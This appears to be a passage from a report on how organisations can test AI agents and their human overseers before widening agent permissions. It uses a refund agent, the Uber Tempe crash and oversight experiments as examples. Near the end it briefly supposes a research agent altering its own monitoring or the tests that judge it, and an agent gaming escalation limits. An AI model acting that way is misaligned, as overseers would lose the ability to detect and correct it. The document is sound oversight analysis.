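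This works only if an error that one method misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. That is doubtful for refunds, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but hardly anyone complains about being paid too much. The retailer should therefore estimate wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, and complaints will be almost useless for estimating wrong payments.

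For those, the retailer probably has to check a random sample of payments that nobody has questioned, and the rule of three applies to that sample as well. To rule out a rate of one unnoticed wrong payment in 1,000, it would have to check 2,995 payments and find nothing wrong. At ten minutes each, that would take about 500 hours, and tired auditors will still miss some errors.

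## How can it be shown that human overseers do their job?

The staff who approve an agent's payments miss some errors, and so do the auditors who check those payments afterward. A company can easily show that it employs approvers, but showing that they would stop a harmful action is much harder, because harmful actions are usually rare and the ones that everyone misses go uncounted.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

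On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its overseer, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian. By the NTSB's account, Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down, distracted by her phone, and looked up about one second before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

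Uber would have done well on a checklist, because it had trained Vasquez, banned phone use at the wheel and given her working brakes. It also had a camera pointed at her, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed how its drivers behaved. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. If Vasquez's behavior that night was typical, a supervisor who watched ten minutes of video from each driver every week would very likely have noticed it.

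The NTSB also criticized Uber for not dealing with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. This is a problem for any company that relies on overseers, because their attention may decline as the agent improves. A test of the overseers in the first month may therefore be poor evidence of how attentive they will be in the twelfth.

### What does Article 14 require?

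Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to an online edition of *Article 14*, it takes effect on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for those that are part of products already covered by EU safety law.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

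Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and correct them. For the refund agent, the two approaches would produce quite different evidence:

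| What the overseer needs | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the agent's weaknesses | A training certificate | The share of known faults the overseer catches |
| Resistance to automation bias | A signed briefing | Accuracy when the agent's recommendation is wrong |
| Power to override | A job description | The share of overrides that a later review finds correct |
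| Power to stop the agent | A stop button | The time from the first sign of trouble to a complete stop, in an unannounced drill |

The studies in the right-hand column cost more. Langer and colleagues point out that they need people trained in experimental methods, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. They suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but it could miss a case like Uber's, where most of the checklist answers would have been clear and reassuring. A company could instead test overseers directly wherever a missed fault could cause serious harm.

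*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites earlier work that lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the retailer's case, a member of staff must be able to block the refund, see the receipt, stay alert enough to read it, and care whether the claim is honest. A checklist is useful for the first two, because the retailer can check them by looking at its software. If the approval screen doesn't show the receipt, the retailer doesn't need an experiment to know that staff will miss forgeries. Paperwork is weakest on the other two requirements, because they concern how people behave.

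### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. He concluded that most of the research contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms well. People often accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and tended to do so more harshly for Black defendants.

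Green also argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it legitimizes systems that a government might otherwise have rejected. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Green replies that if the court didn't trust the tool's scores, it should have kept them from judges until the scores improved.

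Oversight rules also move blame toward the person with the least control over the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had decided to put only one person in the car and not to check on her.

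One reply to Green is that human oversight sometimes works. Green cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's can also help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) addresses the criticism that oversight merely legitimizes imperfect systems. In response, it examines when oversight is effective, judging effectiveness by whether risk falls.

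Another reply is that companies using agents have few alternatives to human supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as they work, because no test before launch can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and reviewing the finished output misses errors. This is a good argument that somebody or something should be watching, but it doesn't show that people can do it well.

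Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions that a judge cannot check when deciding, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Oversight of refunds may work better than oversight of risk scores, because a refund clerk can often check whether the parcel arrived.

Green's claim that people oversee algorithms badly is supported by many experiments, whereas the claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems rests mainly on a few cases and on reasoning about incentives. But the remedy Green proposes does not depend on the second claim. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish experimental evidence that the planned oversight works, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public would review the agency's case, and the agency would keep monitoring the overseers after adoption. Green is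 therefore proposing a process gate followed by an observed-behavior gate, both applied to the people as well as the software.

### Why approval rates say little

The easiest figure to collect about overseers is how often they approve the agent's proposed actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and its overseer rejects 700. The approval rate is 93%, but the overseer could be doing the job very well or pressing buttons at random.

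| Overseer | Actions rejected | Harmful actions caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 7% at random | 700 | 0.7 on average | 93% |
| Skilled but cautious | 700 | 9 | 93% |
| Perfect | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |

About half the time, the random overseer will catch none of the ten harmful actions. The perfect overseer has nearly the same approval rate as the one who approves everything. A manager who set a target for rejections, to prove that staff were paying attention, would therefore penalize the best overseer and could encourage the others to reject harmless actions. Green notes that several official policies come close to this mistake by treating frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight.

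The company can tell these overseers apart only if it knows which actions were harmful, just as Utah could judge its reviewing physicians only if it knew which prescriptions were wrong.

### What do Claude Code's users do?

The largest body of data on people overseeing agents comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, it used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

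Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how habits differ with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

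Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible. A programmer who watches for trouble may well oversee the agent better than one who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds.

The figures on interruptions don't show that they helped, however. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% were cases where the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with preventing harm. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, in which case experience may not have changed their behavior.

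Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. It could not detect reviews that customers did later in their own systems, so the true figures may be higher.

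#### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that provides the sort of evidence approval rates can't. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

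Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command they were shown. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have caught 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, who would have to deal with a deleted database themselves. Anthropic was also making the case for a new product feature. But the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and subtle ones would presumably have got past more people. With over a thousand testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way.

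Real users do not seem much more attentive to these requests. By August, they were approving 97% of them. About half of active command-line users had written standing permission rules, and most of these rules allowed almost any command. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. They may have been choosing between designs more than looking for dangers, but they were evidently reading the plans. A company might get more from its overseers by asking them to make five significant decisions a day instead of 200 trivial ones.

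Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to the outcome that matters, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Auto mode also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so automated monitors need this kind of testing as much as people do.

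### How do careful people miss faults?

Experiments have found several ways in which people fail at oversight even when they are trying, so laziness doesn't fully explain these failures.

#### Errors that look like success

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a silent defect that passed the available checks. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their bodies responded, and asked them how confident they were.

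Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Because participants were active and often felt vigilant, neither a log of their clicks nor a questionnaire would have shown who missed the defect.

Better displays don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got the aquarium task wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

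The researchers then built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a company that judged the display by review time or its staff's confidence would have called it a success.

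People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. As with any process gate, sensible steps can still produce a wrong answer, and describing those steps can make the answer more convincing.

#### Automation bias

An overseer who sees the agent's recommendation first may struggle to form an independent opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

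| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These were experts judging the kind of image they read at work. However, the setup was artificial, and no patient's care depended on their answers.

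*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites similar results from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, people defer to the AI more when its answer is harder to check, and showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help.

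Telling people about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, probably isn't enough either. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The retailer could measure the effect by giving staff similar refund requests with and without the agent's recommendation. If staff catch 80% of forged receipts on their own but only 40% when the agent has marked the claim as valid, the retailer could try hiding the recommendation until they have made a first decision.

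#### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

An agent's harmful actions may be much rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players searched for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Ten harmful actions in 10,000 is 0.1%, which falls in the rarer group. Overseers at work may perform differently from people playing a game, and the rarest items may have been harder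 to recognize for other reasons, but the result gives no reason to assume that an ordinary overseer would catch nine of the ten.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling a target from a harmless item, but after hundreds of empty images they needed more evidence before they would report one. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

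The published figures may overstate the effect, because small studies reported the most extreme results, possibly because less striking ones went unpublished. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, so there is less evidence about the very rare targets that most overseers of agents look for. But if the analysis is right, more training in what a forged receipt looks like will not help much, because the staff can already recognize one but have stopped expecting to see any.

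### Testing overseers before launch

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, because an infusion pump that works perfectly can still kill a patient if a nurse misreads the screen or misplaces a decimal point when entering the dose. Where such errors could cause serious harm, the FDA expects manufacturers to carry out human factors validation, which tests the finished device with its intended users.

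Under guidance the FDA issued in 2016, a device manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It then recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, and gives them only the training that real users would get. The test takes place some time after the training, since people forget. Participants use the device in realistic conditions while observers record errors and near misses. Afterward, the observers ask each person what went wrong and why.

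The retailer could do the same with 15 of its refund staff. The critical tasks might be spotting a forged receipt, refusing a payment and shutting the agent down. The staff would use the real approval screen, with a queue of requests waiting and the phone ringing. If four of them pressed "pause notifications", believing that it stopped the agent, the retailer would have found a dangerous fault that neither a training record nor a test of the agent could reveal.

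Testing 15 people is enough to find common problems. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. If one user in 100 would, the chance is only 14%. The FDA's approach therefore depends less on a pass mark than on understanding each error and redesigning the device so that the error can't easily happen again.

Human factors validation is a process gate for overseers. The test lasts an hour or two and participants know they are being tested, so it shows what they can do when they are trying but doesn't show what they do during routine work. Vasquez would almost certainly have passed a test of whether she could see a pedestrian and brake.

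### Seeded-error tests

Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

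This is a seeded-error test, which places known faults among real cases and counts how many the overseers catch. The retailer could add invented refund requests with forged receipts to its staff's normal queue. It would need to ensure that approving one never sends money, just as Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw.

#### How many faults?

The calculation is the same as for an agent's clean record, with missed faults in place of failures. If an overseer's true catch rate were 90%, the chance of catching 29 faults in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So if the overseer catches all 29, the retailer can be 95% confident that the catch rate is above 90%.

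| Catch rate to show, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if all are caught | Faults needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The retailer should choose the number of faults and the number of allowed misses before it starts. It should also count how many genuine requests the overseer rejects, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch all 29 faults.

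Good staff will often fail a test that allows no misses. An overseer who catches 95% of faults, comfortably above the standard, has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a person is careless. With 46 faults and one allowed miss, the same overseer would pass about 32% of the time, so the retailer would need a much larger test to treat people fairly. It could also use the first results only to decide who should get more training or a longer test.

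Testing each person separately takes time. If one request in 100 is a planted fault and a staff member handles 80 requests a shift, that person will need about 36 shifts to see 29 planted faults. Ten people could see that many between them in four shifts, but each would have seen only about three. Someone who usually catches half of the faults would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. The combined result measures the team's average, so it may not reveal that one person hardly checks the requests.

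#### Does the test change what it measures?

Planting faults makes them more common, and people find common things more easily. If the retailer adds 100 forged receipts to 10,000 requests that already contain ten, the share of requests with forged receipts rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Staff may then catch nearly all of the forgeries, both planted and real. If the retailer records this result and stops the test, the catch rate could fall back to its earlier level.

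Becker and colleagues measured the benefit of planting targets. Their participants looked for a letter among similar letters, and only a few of the ordinary trials contained a target. In one experiment, participants found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% when the researchers added trials that always had a target. False alarms did not increase. Planting faults is therefore useful for improving detection as well as testing it, provided that it continues. A company that always plants faults at the same rate measures its overseers under their real working conditions.

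But when participants searched for two letters and only one of them was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this was because the planted targets drew people's eyes toward similar shapes instead of making them search more of the image. If the retailer plants only forged receipts, its staff may get better at catching those but not at noticing a customer who has claimed twice for the same parcel.

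Researchers disagree about how much seeding helps compared with the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen for cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, which used short bursts of common targets with feedback after each answer, raised both detection and false alarms. A retailer could tolerate a few more false alarms, since a wrongly delayed refund is easy to put right, but in a hospital they might lead to unnecessary biopsies.

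Caruso and colleagues found that the rare-target effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, perhaps because this kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Airport screeners who catch a planted threat are instead reminded that there are threats to find. The retailer could likewise tell staff about the planted faults, including the ones they missed, without telling them each time a routine approval was correct.

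#### Do drills predict real vigilance?

Staff may learn to recognize the tests. If every planted request comes from a customer account created that morning, an experienced clerk will soon notice and, perhaps without meaning to cheat, will examine those requests carefully and approve the others with little checking. This resembles evaluation awareness in AI models. Reusing real frauds from previous months, with the names and amounts changed, would make the tests harder to recognize.

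The timing of the test also matters. Anthropic's testers were about three times as likely to catch the dangerous command early in a session as after 50 requests. A morning drill announced in advance would show how well the staff can perform at their best. To measure their usual performance, the retailer would have to spread the planted faults over whole shifts, including the last hour before a holiday weekend.

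The best way to check a drill is to compare its catch rate with the catch rate for real faults. Suppose staff catch 90% of planted forgeries in a year, and an audit of both approved and rejected requests from the same period finds 40 real forgeries, of which staff had stopped 18. Their real catch rate is about 45%, and the planted cases were too easy or obvious. If the two rates are close, the retailer has some reason to trust the drill in months with too few real forgeries to count. The auditors should judge each request without knowing what the staff decided, because otherwise they may defer to their colleagues just as the staff defer to the agent.

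For the most serious failures, there may be no real cases to compare. Uber could not have waited for several fatal crashes to find out which of its drivers were watching the road, but it could have monitored their eyes. After the crash, it put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Attention is only a surrogate endpoint, since a driver can stare at the road and still react too late, but a driver who is looking at a phone will not see a pedestrian. The retailer can use its logs in the same way. If a clerk approves a $900 refund two seconds after it appears and never opens the receipt, the retailer can tell without planting a forgery that the clerk did not check it.

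## How can the two kinds of gate be combined?

A retailer that has tested both its agent and its refund staff still has to decide what each result allows the agent to do. Most recent proposals recommend staged autonomy, which means widening an agent's permissions in steps and requiring new evidence at each one. The permissions depend mostly on process gates at the start, when the agent has no record, and more on observed behavior as the record grows.

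### The steps and the evidence for each

Before the agent handles any real request, the retailer tests it on past and invented ones, so failure harms nobody. If the agent fails, the retailer fixes it and tests it again on cases the developers have not seen.

The agent then runs in shadow mode on live requests. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep online services running, recommends read-only access for agents at this stage. The retailer learns how the agent performs on requests that nobody chose for a test.

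During supervised action, the agent acts only after a person approves. The survey proposes that each action come with a preview of its effect, a check that it worked and a way to undo it. The retailer needs evidence about the approvers as well as the agent, so this is the natural time to run seeded-error tests.

Finally, the agent acts alone within a narrow scope. The survey suggests starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Frequent actions build a record quickly, and reversibility limits the harm from mistakes.

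*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, has similar steps. It lists evidence for moving between them, such as how often people override the agent, how often it declines a task and how many incidents occur. It sets no thresholds because these depend on the kind of work. That is reasonable, but it leaves users to choose the thresholds, which is the hardest decision.

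An agent should lose permissions more easily than it gains them, because promoting a bad agent can cost customers money, while demoting a good one by mistake wastes some staff time. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, require both evidence and a person's recorded approval to promote an agent, but their system demotes it automatically when its work gets worse. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes the same asymmetry and adds the rule that an agent never sets its own autonomy.

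A good promotion rule is surprisingly hard to write. Weber and Taneja's rule requires the share of outputs that people correct in a block of cases to be below a limit and lower than it was three blocks earlier. An agent that needed no corrections in the earlier block can't qualify, because its rate can't fall below zero. A more serious problem is that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and therefore recommend periodic seeded checks.

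An agent may also need to lose permissions even if it has made no mistakes. The survey of service agents says a promotion should lapse if the evidence, the agent's interface or its working conditions change materially. For example, if the warehouse stops sending delivery scans, the refund agent should return to shadow mode until the retailer has checked how well it works without them.

### Four proposals from 2026

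The principle of validated deployment, which AI developers and governments discussed in 2026, is the broadest of the four. Under it, the rules for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent should depend on how independently it acts, how sensitive its work is and what it can do. Developers build the tests, the organization using the agent sets its permissions, and outside evaluators check the results. The principle is sensible, but it does not specify how many cases are required or what failure rate is acceptable.

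*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a method used at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate what an agent can do on a five-level scale, and the rating limits the permissions it can receive. They then choose a permission level within that limit based on risk, reversibility and who will be accountable.

ExxonMobil has applied this to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out whole repairs alone, but it works under supervision because a badly run repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say the two cases demonstrate that the method manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates or incidents. The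 cases show that a large company can use the method, but not that it prevents harm.

In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) propose five stages for agents that map disasters from satellite images. After ordinary tests, the agent replays past emergencies using only the images available at the time, and the emergency service compares its maps with those that analysts delivered. The agent then runs in shadow mode during live emergencies, submits maps to the usual quality checks and eventually handles minor tasks alone. An agent that fails a gate is demoted, and any drift ends its independence. The emergency service sets the thresholds.

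Angelidis and colleagues also reviewed 12 studies that test such agents. Only one study repeated its runs, three included tasks with no valid answer, and none measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. One agent scored 79.7% for completing tasks but only 25.4% for using its tools correctly on the same queries. In another study, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another rejected 90%. No agent has formally passed the first of the five gates, partly because no study measured everything that gate requires. The later stages are untried because nobody has published a replay or shadow-mode study of these agents.

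*READY or Not* qualifies an agent together with a rule for sending its less confident answers to a person. When Chatrath and colleagues tested this on audits of patient records, 15 of the 16 agents met the 76% target, but one did so only by sending every case to a clinician. The agent that failed, GLM-5.2, sent just 10.9% of cases to a clinician and scored 76.2%. It failed because, with only 375 cases in the final test, its true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

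No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and calculated how far this figure could fall before each agent stopped qualifying. For Sonnet 5 it could fall to 67.7%, but for GPT-5.6 Luna only to 89.0%. Careful people often miss an agent's errors, so a company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on such a result, particularly when the margin is as small as Luna's.

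None of these proposals includes published results from an agent that moved through every step on live work. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a customer-service email agent similar to the refund agent, but presents it as an illustration rather than an evaluation.

Utah's prescription pilots are closer to a real trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the company has reported higher agreement rates elsewhere, though those may count different cases.

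Doctronic's count of 250 reviewed decisions restarts for each drug class (Medical Economics, 2026). This is a good idea, because a long record on blood pressure tablets cannot then substitute for one on blood thinners. But a count alone would open the gate regardless of what the physicians found. At 91% agreement, they would have disagreed with about 22 of 250 recommended renewals.

### A full gate for the refund agent

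Suppose the retailer wants to raise its agent's limit from $200 to $500. The agent would make about 100 payments a day in this range, averaging $350 each. The thresholds below are illustrative.

The retailer first decides what failure rate it can accept. It chooses one wrong payment in 500, which would cost about $25,000 a year. A limit of one in 5,000 would cut this to about $2,600, but auditors would have to check about 15,000 payments without finding a mistake, which would take 2,500 hours at ten minutes each.

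The retailer also decides that the agent may pay a claim or pass it to staff, but never refuse one. This protects honest customers from wrongful refusals. The agent could then avoid mistakes by passing every difficult case to staff, so the retailer also limits how often it may do this.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Nothing outside the test system | At most one wrong payment on 473 past requests, none in ten tries at each of 50 invented frauds, and no payment when the approval service is off | Any failed test |
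| Shadow mode, 15 days | Make decisions that staff do not see | At most one wrong payment in a random sample of 473, and no more than 30% of requests passed to staff | A second wrong payment in the sample |
| Supervised action, 24 days | Pay after a member of staff approves | At most one wrong payment among 2,370 proposals, and staff miss at most five of 50 planted forgeries | A second wrong proposal |
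| Limited independence, 30 days | Pay one claim in ten alone, up to $5,000 a day in total | No wrong payments among about 300 | One wrong payment |
| Independence up to $500 | Pay alone, up to $50,000 a day in total | Continued audits of 20 random payments a day | Two wrong payments in a month's audits, or any payment above the limit |

The number of cases comes from the earlier confidence calculations. An agent that fails once in 500 cases would have only a 5% chance of passing the supervised step, while one that fails once in 5,000 would have a 92% chance. Allowing one mistake makes the step longer, but it makes the more reliable agent much less likely to be rejected. That agent would fail about a quarter of the time on a 1,497-case test that allowed no mistakes.

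The auditors judge each claim without knowing what the agent or the staff decided. The retailer itself adds the planted forgeries to the approval queue, marked as claims the agent would pay, so the auditors don't count them against the agent. The payment system blocks these forgeries even if staff approve them. A team that catches 80% of forgeries would pass this test about 5% of the time, and a team that catches 95% would pass about 96% of the time.

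If the agent passes and the staff fail, the retailer still needs the staff, because they handle the difficult claims the agent refers to them and take over whenever the agent loses its independence. The agent should therefore stay at the supervised step until the staff pass a new test. Afterward, the retailer should keep planting forgeries among the claims that staff still decide.

#### Losing permissions

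A program outside the agent enforces the limits and carries out demotions without needing approval from the agent or a busy manager. The agent returns to supervised action if two wrong payments turn up in a month's 600 audits. An agent that fails once in 5,000 cases would trigger this rule in fewer than one month in 100. An agent that had deteriorated to one failure in 100 would trigger it 98% of the time, after wrongly paying around $10,000. A payment above $500 returns the agent to shadow mode at once, because it means a control has failed.

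Monthly audits are too slow if fraudsters discover a trick on Saturday morning and share it online, so all payments stop when the daily total reaches $50,000 and resume only after a person investigates. The cap would not detect a small fraud, but it limits how much can be lost each day.

#### Changing the model

A new model has no track record of its own. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a changed agent should not automatically inherit the earlier version's permissions. It also proposes keeping the new version inactive or restricted if the switch fails partway.

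The retailer doesn't have to start over with each new version. It keeps the old version running while the new one takes the tests and replays the last 7,000 requests. Auditors then check every payment that only the new version would make. If they find no wrong ones, the new version goes directly to limited independence for 30 days. Otherwise, it starts in shadow mode. If the supplier withdraws the old model early, staff approve payments until the new one qualifies.

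Smaller changes need fewer checks, and a reworded greeting might require only the tests. Chatrath and colleagues similarly distinguish a change to the agent or its tools, which requires new runs, from a change to the reliability target, which a company can assess from existing results.

### When should a good record count for less?

A clean record is persuasive because a bad agent would probably have failed at least once. So before an organization uses a live record to open a gate, it has to ask whether it could tolerate the failure that would expose a bad agent. The retailer can easily tolerate a wrong payment of $350. If a single failure would be a disaster, lowering the acceptable failure rate doesn't solve the problem.

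Reversibility matters most for this reason, but three other factors affect the balance. If harm spreads faster than people can react, the organization needs automatic limits. If failures are hard to detect, a clean record is weaker evidence, and planted faults and independent checks matter more. If many people are exposed, each step should be smaller.

| | Refund agent | Agent that can delete production data | Agent that assists AI research |
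|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the harm? | Usually, or the retailer can absorb it | Only with a working backup | Perhaps not, if it affects a model already in use |
| How fast does it spread? | Over hours or days | In seconds | Often over months, through later models |
| Will anyone notice? | Audits should find most wrong payments | Missing data, yes, but perhaps not altered data | A subtle fault may look like an ordinary mistake |
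| Who is exposed? | The retailer and its customers | Everyone who relies on the data | Potentially everyone the later models affect |

#### Deleting production data

Suppose an agent deletes old records from a company's live database ten times a week. It would need about 30 weeks without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, and no company would accept losing live data once in every 100 deletions. The company therefore has to rely mainly on a process gate. Before the agent gets access, the company should restore a backup to prove that it can, and make sure that the agent's account can't delete the backups.

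The company could also have the agent hide records instead of erasing them. A separate program would then erase them after 30 days if nobody had objected. Most mistakes would be reversible, so the agent's track record would become a reasonable basis for letting it hide records without a person's approval. Immediate, permanent deletion should still need that approval, however good the track record is.

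#### Assisting AI research

A research agent inside an AI laboratory produces an enormous record, but much of it may be poor evidence. A bug the agent introduces into a safety test might make the next model look safer than it is without anyone noticing for months. The agent's record on small coding tasks is also weak evidence of how it would behave if it could change the laboratory's own safeguards.

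*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) suggests widening what an agent may do only where evidence shows, among other things, that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. Detection is the weak point for a research agent. The laboratory could plant flaws in the agent's code to see whether reviewers find them, and have a separate team repeat important experiments. The agent should not be able to change its monitoring or the tests used to judge it.

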